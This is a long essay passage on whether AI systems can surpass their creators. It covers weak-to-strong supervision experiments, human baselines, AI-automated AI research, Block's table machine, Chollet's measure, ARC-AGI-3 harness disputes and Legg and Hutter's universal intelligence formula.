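Here *r* is how well an expert answers a question, *g* is the chance that an example of that question in the training data came from that expert, and E is the average over test questions. The product is positive when the better expert on a question also writes about it more. If lawyers answer most of the legal questions in the data and doctors most of the medical ones, the model can learn law from the lawyers and medicine from the doctors. If everyone comments equally on everything, this source of improvement disappears.

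The other way is to combine facts that no single writer knows. One writer may know which company employs a certain woman, and another may know where the company is based. Neither alone can work out where the woman's employer is based, but a model that has learned both facts, and how such facts fit together, may be able to. The writers could not find the answer by voting, though they might by talking to each other, so a system that succeeds in this way can surpass a group of people who only vote and still do no better than the same people when they talk.

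### Strong students of weak supervisors

A creator may also be a teacher who corrects a system's work. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied whether a student could surpass such a teacher. They wanted to know how people might one day supervise machines more capable than themselves, and as a stand-in for that situation they had weak language models supervise stronger ones.

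They first trained a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, with some mistakes. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers and treated its score as the ceiling. Their measure, the performance gap recovered, is

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60, the student 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that matched its supervisor would have a PGR of 0.

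A model of the GPT-4 family typically recovered about half of the gap on a range of language tasks when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80 per cent when training also rewarded it for confidence in its own answers, even against the supervisor's labels. Students usually recovered only about 10 per cent when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost nothing with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes more than 40 per cent with supervisors closer to their own size.

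The student had learned a great deal before the supervisor gave it any labels. Burns and colleagues thought the labels might mainly show it which existing abilities to use. They also warned that its earlier training on human text may have made the task artificially easy. So the student surpassed a supervisor that had contributed only a small part of what the student had learned. If the creator includes the people who wrote the text, the experiment does not show that the student surpassed its creator.

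Imitating the supervisor too closely limits the gain. A student that agreed with its supervisor on every example would have the same score. Burns and colleagues found that during training, large students often improved at first and then got worse as they learned the supervisor's mistakes. Larger students were less likely than smaller ones to repeat those mistakes, even though all trained on the same kind of labels.

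Later theory supports this account. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives mathematical bounds showing that the student is limited mainly by the quality of its weak teacher and by training too hard on the teacher's labels. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms the teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. The assumptions are needed to rule out cases where the student disagrees because it is wrong.

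In 2026, agents based on Anthropic's model Claude worked on the same research problem. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the agents recovered 97 per cent of the gap over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, while two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent in roughly a week. The agents spent far more time, since two people working 40 hours each would have spent only 80 hours. Anthropic adds that people chose the problem and the scoring method, and that the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it uses in its products.

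### What a human baseline represents

Evaluators rarely test a system against its creators. They usually compare it with a human baseline, the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks. If these people had no part in making the system, a higher score doesn't directly show how the system compares with its engineers or the people who wrote its training data.

The result can depend on which people the system is compared with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which leaves out children, whose knowledge and abilities are still developing. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) warns that a sample of all ages and states of health, including babies and people with cognitive decline, would make "human-level" easier for a machine to reach. It also objects to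 the idea of a standard human ability and prefers to compare profiles across several abilities. On this view, human data set the units of a scale, much as a convention sets the length of a metre, rather than a target.

An invented example shows how a comparison can depend on which human score is used and how many people are tested. Six people score 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 95 on a test, and a system scores 80. The system beats the human average of 57.5 and five of the six people, but not the best of them. Because there are so few people and their scores vary so much, the average of the population they came from is uncertain. The usual calculation for a small sample gives a 95 per cent interval from about 33 to 82, so the system may not beat that average.

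Testing more people makes the estimate of the average more precise, but it also tends to raise the best score, because each new person might be exceptional. "Better than the best human tested" is therefore a stronger claim with 600 people than with six. Neither sample is certain to include anyone as able as the system's designer.

Time and incentives also matter. People paid the same for a guess as for a careful answer may stop early, and their scores then measure effort as well as ability. An expert with an hour may do worse than a less able person with a week. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving people and machines the same instructions, examples, answer format and access to tools. Conditions still differ under identical rules, because a person tires and a program can make many attempts in the time a person needs for one.

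Guidance from 2025 shows that evaluators often neglected these steps. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) found that a surprising number of tests presented as measures of human-like performance used no human data. When people answered questions from common tests again for the study, they often disagreed with the single answer marked as correct. On such questions, a machine can score above people by agreeing with the test's author. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to publish statistics on human performance and describe important differences between the human and machine tests. Under the standard, developers with no human baseline should explain why and offer another way to interpret the score.

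These recommendations make a comparison with people in general more reliable. To compare a system with its creator, the evaluator also has to recruit the right people, who might be the system's programmers, the people who wrote its data, or the researchers whose work it is meant to take over.

### Systems that help to make systems

The creator can also be an earlier system. In Rosenbloom's terms, a being made by people is artificial to the first degree, a being made by that one is artificial to the second, and so on. A second-degree system may surpass the machine that made it but not the people who made that machine, or the reverse.

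Good's argument for an intelligence explosion concerns a chain of machines, each designing a better one. Chalmers showed in his paper on the singularity that the argument needs neither a machine as broadly capable as Good's ultraintelligent one nor a single quantity called intelligence. He replaced intelligence with any capacity *G* for which an increase in *G* brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with *G*. He suggested programming ability as a candidate.

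Suppose people have a programming ability of 100 and can write a program with an ability of 110. If each program can create a successor 10 per cent better than itself, the next abilities are 121 and about 133, and the series grows without limit. Chalmers allowed for obstacles that might stop the series in practice, such as disasters or a decision not to continue.

The argument for an explosion depends largely on the gains being proportionate. Suppose instead that the creators score 100, the first program improves on them by 10 points, its successor by 5, the next by 2.5, and so on. Every system is better than the one that made it, but none exceeds 120. So an explosion doesn't follow from one system surpassing its creator, or even from each system in a long series doing so. Rosenbloom doubted that there is enough room above human intelligence for more than a few steps of steady percentage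 growth.

Chalmers also needed a link between *G* and something people care about, which he called *H*. Programs might become ever better at writing programs without becoming better at medicine or physics. His argument applies to *H* only if large enough increases in *G* also produce increases in *H*. Good's version used intelligence as both *G* and *H*, which hid the need for a link.

Whether any real ability meets Chalmers's condition depends on what it takes to make a better AI system. Part of the work is engineering, such as making training code run faster. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to speed it up without failing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. According to Anthropic, a skilled human researcher would need four to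 eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

All these figures come from Anthropic, which makes the model. It does not report how many people the human figure is based on, or how far they would get with more time. It also warns against reading 52 as a speed-up in real training, and says the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was. The comparison is still better evidence than many, because each model gets the same task and rules. If the human figure is sound, Claude is well ahead of a skilled researcher at one part of making AI systems.

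Choosing what to do next is another part. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's in 64 per cent of cases. For another 127 moments, at which the researcher had made a strong choice, the copy rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 per cent of the time. The result depended largely on which moments were chosen, and Anthropic does not treat the 64 per cent as a fair comparison between model and human.

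In September 2026, Anthropic also reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the figure.

Outside tests of whole research projects have been less favourable. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing for experiments. An author of the original paper then graded the result as a conference reviewer would. The grades were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

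The agents did all the engineering. They debugged their equipment and ran hundreds of experiments without help on the research itself. They started with ideas much like those of the human authors, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. Automated reviews pointed out many of the faults the authors later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

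The agents had six days, while the original authors had worked on their questions for months. Both agents finished early, though, and spent less than half of their model budget, which suggests that they would not have used more time well. The evidence is also limited because it covers only two papers, and because the reviewers knew that a machine had written the results and may have preferred their own approach. Another run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around the model, failed in similar ways.

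Other researchers have used acceptance by a conference as the test. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a paper with a chain of AI agents. Three failed, and an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors accepted the fourth. Reporting only the fourth would have made the system look much more reliable. Kirgis and colleagues add that ordinary peer review is erratic. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

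The results from Anthropic and Kirgis and colleagues are compatible because they concern different kinds of work. Claude did best where someone had fixed the goal and a program could score each attempt, as with the training code and the 97 per cent result. The agents that failed had to decide which evidence would answer the question and when to start again.

The remaining disagreement is about how much each kind of work contributes to better AI systems. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from many small improvements and that ideas as important as the current architecture of language models come years apart. If so, a system could greatly speed up the development of its successors without good judgement about what to study. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the development of leading models depends on open-ended research. If that share is large, programming ability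 alone will not satisfy Chalmers's condition, because a better programmer would not be proportionately better at making the next system.

The division of labour also affects who counts as the creator of the next model. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, while people still chose most of the goals. On those figures, the creator of the next Claude is the company's staff and the current Claude working together. The new model could outperform the current Claude and every engineer, each tested alone, and still do worse than the engineers and the current Claude together.

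## How much of a system's skill should be credited to its creator?

Even if a system outscores everyone who helped make it, a critic can say that the score reflects its makers' intelligence and not its own. A phrase book contains better Finnish than most tourists can speak, but the credit belongs to whoever compiled it. If the critic is right, an examiner who records every score correctly can still get the comparison wrong by crediting the system with some of its creator's ability.

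### Block's table machine

The philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known version of this argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was arguing against the behaviourist view that anything disposed to behave intelligently is intelligent. Turing's test is close to this view, since a machine passes if a judge who exchanges typed messages with it, without seeing it, cannot tell it from a person.

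Block imagined a machine that passes a one-hour test by looking up its replies. People can type only so many characters in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. The programmers go through all of them and store on tape the ones in which one side reads like an ordinary person. Each time the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the reply that comes next.

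Block thought the machine might pass but had no more intelligence than a toaster. He credited the intelligence in its replies to the programmers, who had decided which conversations were sensible. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he called psychologism. On this view, two systems could respond identically to anything anyone might say to them even if only one were intelligent.

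Nobody could build the table. Suppose the judge makes 20 remarks in an hour, choosing each from a million sentences. Even with a single stored reply for each situation, the table would need about 10<sup>120</sup> entries, and the observable universe has only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Block replied to this objection that his argument was about what intelligence is, so the machine only had to be conceivable. That seems right, but it limits what the example can show about real machines. A computer that converses well for an hour on any subject is far too small to hold the table. It must work out most of its replies from something much more compact, so the critic can't assume that a programmer thought of them first.

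*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply by Hanoch Ben-Yami, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows this. One easily found difference is that the machine has nothing left to say after an hour, while a person can carry on. But the programmers could extend the table to cover a lifetime, and a judge would then have to look for another difference.

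It is also unclear why the origin of the replies should matter. If the table's intelligence belongs to its programmers, every machine's intelligence might seem to belong to its designers, and a pupil's to her teachers. Block rejected this because he thought that if designers build a machine that can reason and learn, the intelligence it then shows is its own. The problem with the table is that all the thinking took place before the conversation began.

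A variation on the example supports him. If random electrical noise happened to write the same table onto a blank tape, the machine would give the same replies and no programmer would deserve credit for them, but the machine would be no more intelligent than before. So the table's human origin is not what disqualifies it. Samuel's checkers program also had a human origin, yet it found weights for its features that Samuel did not know.

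### The Lovelace Test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, objected that Turing's test encourages trickery. They wrote that people who build programs to pass it know they have only tried to fool the judge. They proposed a test that depends on what the makers know, and named it after Ada Lovelace, who had denied that a machine could originate anything.

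A system passes the Lovelace Test if it meets three conditions. It must produce some output, such as a story or a proof. The output must come from processes the system can repeat, not from a hardware fluke. And the designers, or anyone with their knowledge and resources, must be unable to explain how the system produced the output by appeal to its architecture, stored knowledge and basic functions. Block's machine fails because its programmers can point to the place on the tape where they stored each reply.

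A system does not pass the test just by surprising its designer. Bringsjord distinguished surprising results from creative ones in an interview that Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020) wrote up. A designer may be astonished by a program's move and then see exactly where it came from after studying the program for an afternoon.

Deciding what counts as an explanation is difficult. Suppose a language model writes a good joke. Its engineers can say that training adjusted billions of numbers until the model predicted text well, and that those numbers made this joke likely. If that counts as an explanation, no language model passes. If the engineers must show why the numbers produced this joke and not another, they usually can't, so models pass very easily. Even a model that gives the same wrong answer to a sum every time would pass if nobody could trace the reason.

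A failure to explain a system therefore shows that it is opaque, and opacity can have many causes. Imagine that two companies own copies of the same chess program. One has the programmers' notes. The other lost its notes in a fire, and its programmers have forgotten how the program works. Both copies play the same moves, so the fire cannot have made the second one more intelligent. Working out how a program chose its moves would not make it less intelligent either, just as a full account of a mathematician's brain would not show that she had been bad at mathematics.

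The test works better as a test of credit, because designers who cannot explain an output will find it hard to claim that they thought of it first. But the system may not deserve the credit either. If the model memorised its joke from a web page that none of the engineers had read, they could not explain the joke, but the credit would belong to whoever wrote the page.

### Chollet's measure

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, proposes a way to separate the two contributions. It distinguishes skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires skill. Anyone with enough time and money can give a system skill at a task, either by writing in the answers or by training it on huge numbers of examples. High skill is therefore weak evidence of intelligence until an examiner knows what answers or training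 the system was given.

Chollet's measure accounts for priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. Priors are what the system starts with, including anything its designers built in. Experience is what it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty reflects how much the test situations differ from those it practised on.

He defined all three with algorithmic complexity. Let *S* be the shortest program that does the task to a required standard. The priors *P* are the fraction of *S* that the system's starting state already supplies. The experience *E* is the fraction that its training data add to what it already has. The generalisation difficulty *GD* is the fraction still missing from the shortest program that handles the practice situations perfectly. For a single task and a single course of training, the core of the measure is

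*GD* / (*P* + *E*)

A system rates highly if it reaches the required level of skill on a task that practice alone would not have taught, with little help from its priors or its data. The full formula divides how far the task goes beyond practice by how much of this help the system had, and multiplies the result by the value placed on the task and by the required level of skill. It then averages over possible courses of training and over every task in the chosen range.

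In the following invented example, two systems learn an unfamiliar board game, and the required standard is a score of 70.

| | Prepared system | Unprepared system |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 90 | 75 |
| Priors, *P* | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Experience, *E* | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Generalisation difficulty, *GD* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *GD* / (*P* + *E*) | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The prepared system wins by 15 points but gets only half the rating. Its designers had studied the game and written 60 per cent of a solution into it, and practice supplied the other 40 per cent, so the system had nothing left to work out. The unprepared system received half a solution from its designers and practice combined, and worked out the rest itself.

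The result depends on the required standard, because skill above it adds no credit. If the examiners had asked for 80, the unprepared system would have received no credit for this game.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because no program can find the algorithmic complexity of every object and nobody can measure how much of a solution a person's brain contained at birth. Researchers instead try to hold priors and experience roughly equal by choosing tasks that are new to everyone and need only very basic knowledge.

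A situation can be new to a program even though its programmer foresaw it and wrote a rule for it, in which case the programmer did the generalising. Chollet therefore asked for "developer-aware generalisation", the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met. Block's machine doesn't show this ability, because the people who filled in its table had already considered every conversation that would be new to it.

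*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, questions whether Chollet has fully captured what intelligence is. One speaker grants that efficiency in acquiring skills is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that the ordinary notion reduces to it. The other had always thought of intelligence as a capacity, not a process. Their doubts seem reasonable, since an experienced surgeon may learn almost nothing from a difficult case she handles well, and most people would still say that she had used her intelligence.

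Chollet's measure is clearly better than the Lovelace Test for assigning credit, though, because it depends on how much the makers supplied, not on whether they can explain the result. A system can also beat its creator at a game and still be less intelligent by this measure, if it needed far more practice.

### The ARC-AGI benchmarks

Chollet published his paper with a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, runs the benchmarks. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

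The puzzles gradually lost their novelty. As the foundation explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a developer can have a model generate similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. The foundation believes the puzzles became familiar this way, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt gave the grids as numbers and never mentioned ARC-AGI or the colours, yet the model's reasoning used the benchmark's own colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta. This is good evidence that Gemini 3 had trained on ARC-AGI material, but it does not show how much the training helped.

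ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few controls, but gets no instructions and is not told what counts as winning. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and rely on basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and things that pursue goals. The designers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than the two separate solutions joined together. Only 25 of the games are public, and the private ones are harder and deliberately unlike them.

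A player's score depends on how many actions it uses compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the system takes *a*, it scores

(*h* / *a*)<sup>2</sup>

up to a maximum of 115 per cent. A system that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. Later levels carry more weight, and a system cannot make up for unfinished levels by being quick on the others. Reasoning between actions costs nothing, so the score penalises a system for trying things out in the game but not for thinking at length.

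The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means only that at least two people, out of roughly ten who tried, finished each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. Overall, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or about 42 per cent.

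The baseline for each level is also the median among only the people who completed it. A score of 100 per cent therefore means doing about as well as a typical successful player on every level of every game, which very few people would manage. OpenAI estimates the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games.

### GPT-6 Astra and the harness

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model on the official leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.16 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that, on the semi-private games the foundation uses to test commercial models, the new model scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. A harness is the software around a model that manages its context, tools and attempts during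 a test.

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface. After each move, the model keeps only the notes it selects and loses the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises the record when it grows too long.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
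|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent at every reasoning setting. Without it, Astra scored 34 points below that even at the maximum setting. Keeping the model's earlier reasoning evidently mattered more than letting it reason longer about each move.

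OpenAI had already argued for these features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official harness and 38.3 per cent with the two settings turned on. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest parts of the record once it passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out each game afresh at every turn. OpenAI argued that it trains and sells its models with both settings on, so a test without those settings is a poor measure of how the models perform in use.

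The Decoder reported that ARC Prize defended its standard setup by arguing that a fair comparison needs the same conditions for every company. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. In its view, one shows how models compare under identical conditions, and the other shows how well a model does with its maker's own tools. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

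Both positions are reasonable, but it is misleading to compare scores from the two harnesses without making the difference clear. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates" the benchmark, and its results table puts Astra's 99.9 per cent beside 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A footnote mentions the harness used for Astra, but Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

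### Whose intelligence is in the harness?

ARC Prize has long worried that benchmarks credit systems with their developers' intelligence. It complained that systems that learned to play Atari games "encoded developer intelligence", and it says that ARC-AGI-3 is not meant to measure how much human intelligence went into a system built for the test. To show how easily a benchmark could end up measuring this, the foundation released a harness that solves the public games by replaying recorded human play. Its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a "Human Intelligence Harness" at 95.3 per cent on those games. Replaying recordings is like using a small version of Block's table. It works because people have already solved the games, so it would be useless on a new one.

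Most harnesses are less blatant, and it can be hard to tell how much knowledge of the games they contain. Researchers working with ARC Prize built harnesses around three public games. ARC Prize then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had no access to. With the harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game rose from zero to 97.1 per cent. On another game, it scored zero with or without the harness. The Duke team had supplied a strategy that suited some games and not others, so the team seems to deserve credit for part of the 97.1 per cent.

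This is a reason to be cautious about very high scores from outside developers. Strands Agents, which makes a harness, reports 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5, the model that scored 30.16 per cent officially. On the community leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, developers report their own scores on the public games, and three of these scores are 99 per cent or higher. Anyone can study those games before designing a harness, so a high score on them cannot establish developer-aware generalisation.

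Astra's 99.9 per cent is stronger evidence, because ARC Prize ran the test itself on games that are not public. OpenAI says that its settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. What the settings do supports this, since keeping and summarising earlier reasoning gives a model no information about how any game works. OpenAI's engineers deserve credit for giving Astra a good memory, but that does not earn them credit for its solutions, just as giving people memory does not earn evolution credit for the crosswords they solve.

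The human testers also kept their memories. Someone who forgot every thought after each move, apart from a few written notes, would probably score much lower than 48 per cent. For comparing Astra with people, the adapter therefore seems fairer than the Standard harness. That would change if the model could also write and run programs during the game, as Astra did in a separate test, where it built its own maze solver and planning tools. ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people had no such help.

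With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize accepts that Astra has passed human parity in action efficiency. It had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even once machines could finish the games. It still declines to call Astra an AGI, and Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize's reason is that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are much simpler than the real world.

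Action efficiency is also only part of Chollet's measure, because it counts the experience a player gains inside a game but not what the player knew beforehand. If OpenAI had trained Astra on thousands of similar games, Astra's priors would be larger and its rating under Chollet's formula lower, but its ARC-AGI-3 score would be the same. The human testers had advantages too, including years of handling objects and, for many, playing video games. Astra learned these games from fewer actions than the typical successful player did, but the scores don't measure how much preparation each needed to do so.

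## What follows if intelligence is success across many environments?

Under Chollet's measure, preparation lowers a system's rating. An older measure, by Legg and Hutter (2006), counts only success, regardless of preparation. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, they looked for what well-known psychologists' definitions of intelligence had in common. They concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that chooses actions in response to what it observes. They then turned this definition into a formula that gives every agent, human or machine, a single number.

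### From a coin game to a formula

An environment is anything that receives an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The rewards are numbers, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Legg and Hutter used rewards because they let an agent discover what it is supposed to do without understanding language, as a dog learns a trick for treats.

Their longer paper, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), describes a game in which the player earns a reward for correctly guessing how many heads will show when two coins land. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each, so the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess.

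Suppose a correct guess earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, so that a perfect player would earn 1 in total. An agent that always guesses "one head" has an expected total of 0.5, and an agent that guesses at random has an expected total of about 0.33. This expected total is the agent's value, *V*, in that environment.

Legg and Hutter require that the total reward in any environment be at most 1. This keeps the sums finite and also deals with the problem of comparing quick agents with patient ones. In one of their examples, an agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. Choosing between them requires a decision about how much later rewards count. With the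 total capped, each environment has its own timetable of rewards, and some timetables favour quick agents while others favour patient ones.

The measure covers every environment whose behaviour a program can compute. Games of chance qualify, because a program can compute the probabilities even though it cannot predict each toss. There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give each environment *μ* a weight of 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup>, where *K* is its algorithmic complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Every extra bit halves the weight. The universal intelligence of an agent *π* is then

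Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*(*π*, *μ*)

The justification for favouring simple environments is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58, but examiners would mark 58 wrong. Legg and Hutter wanted agents to do well, on average, when they reason as the examiners expect.

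The formula gives sensible results for simple agents. A random agent scores low. Deep Blue, the IBM computer built to play chess, also scores very low, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. It ranks below a crude program that records which actions have worked well and usually repeats them. Deep Blue's designers could not have beaten it at chess, but they would almost certainly have outranked it on this measure.

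*Universal Intelligence* gives a less certain comparison between people and learning programs. A person should cope well with extremely simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory input, which may help little in an arbitrary environment. On this measure, people might not score much higher than some existing algorithms.

### Why a creation can outrank its creator

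The formula does not include who made the agent. It represents the agent only as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or the probabilities of the possible actions. The rule could describe a program or a person pressing buttons. The formula therefore scores a creator and her system as two separate rules, and neither score limits the other.

A proof also shows that almost any creator can be outranked. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the greatest expected future reward, given the weights and everything it has observed. No computer could run AIXI exactly, because its choices are not computable. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that ordinary programs can score arbitrarily close to AIXI on a version of the measure in which later rewards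 count for less. A program can store AIXI's choices for a large number of steps and then do anything, because the remaining rewards hardly matter.

If AIXI scores 0.8 and a creator scores 0.79, some program scores above 0.795 and so outranks her. The same reasoning applies to any creator who scores below the maximum, even one whose thinking no computer could reproduce.

The proof shows that a better program exists, but it doesn't show that the creator could find it. Nobody has a general method for working out AIXI's choices and filling in the table with them. A creator would have to look for a better program in other ways, such as the trial and learning that improved Samuel's checkers player.

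The program in the proof is also a lookup table, much like Block's conversation machine. Anyone who agrees with Block will say that such a table has no intelligence, whatever it scores. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter instead hold that if a system performs well in a wide range of environments, it does not matter whether it looks intelligent on the inside.

### Two environments and two programming languages

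The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A maze game takes very few instructions in a language with a built-in command for drawing mazes, but more in a language designed for card games. Defining *K* therefore requires choosing a reference machine, which in practice means choosing a programming language.

Suppose there are only two environments. The creator scores 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second. Her system scores 0.3 and 0.95. One reference machine gives the environments complexities of 2 and 5 bits, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. Another machine reverses the complexities.

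| | Creator | System |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the first environment | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Reward in the second environment | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Score with complexities of 2 and 5 bits | 0.231 | 0.105 |
| Score with complexities of 5 and 2 bits | 0.078 | 0.247 |

On the first machine, the creator scores 0.9/4 + 0.2/32, or about 0.231, which is more than twice her system's score. On the second machine, the system scores more than three times as high as she does. The ranking reverses even though neither of them has done anything differently, for the same reason it reversed in the earlier three-task example when the board game was given more weight.

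A much smaller change would be enough to reverse the result. The creator leads by 0.6 in the first environment and trails by 0.75 in the second, so she scores higher overall only if the first has more than 1.25 times the weight of the second. The system therefore wins if the two environments are equally complex, but the creator wins if the first is one bit simpler, because it then has twice the weight of the second.

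According to the invariance theorem, switching from one reference machine to another changes the complexity of any object by at most a fixed number of bits, which does not depend on the object. This is because any program for the old machine will run on the new one with a translator attached, and the same translator works for every program. For an object with a complexity of a million bits, a difference of 3 bits is trivial.

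In the formula for universal intelligence, though, the complexity is an exponent, so a difference of 3 bits can multiply or divide a weight by 8. In the example, the first environment's weight falls from 1/4 to 1/32 and the second's rises from 1/32 to 1/4, so the ratio between them changes by a factor of 64. The theorem allows this, and it would allow far larger changes for a translator between two practical programming languages, which might be thousands of bits long. Weights could then change by a factor of 2 raised to a power in the thousands.

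The invariance theorem is more useful for pure prediction. Leike and Hutter explain that an ideal predictor of a computable sequence makes a limited number of mistakes, and changing the reference machine changes that limit only by a constant. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so it can correct itself. But an agent may never find out what would have happened if it had acted differently, and one bad choice may be impossible to undo.

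### Leike and Hutter's rigged machines

Legg and Hutter knew that relative scores could change with the reference machine. They suggested allowing only simple machines, and expected the choice to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Nine years later, Leike and Hutter showed how large the difference can be when the choice is unrestricted.

One of their constructions uses an environment with two doors. The left door leads to the maximum reward forever, and the right door to no reward ever. Suppose the creator always begins by going left and the system always begins by going right. A program can compute this simple environment, so a reference machine can give it 99.9 per cent of the weight and leave the rest for all other environments in their usual proportions. The creator then scores above 0.999 and the system below 0.001, however well the system does everywhere else. Another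 reference machine, which gives the same weight to an environment with the doors swapped, reverses these scores.

The new machine does not violate the invariance theorem. It reduces the weight of every ordinary environment to a thousandth of its former value, as if the environment's program were about 10 bits longer. A translator of that length is very short, but it is enough to reverse the ranking.

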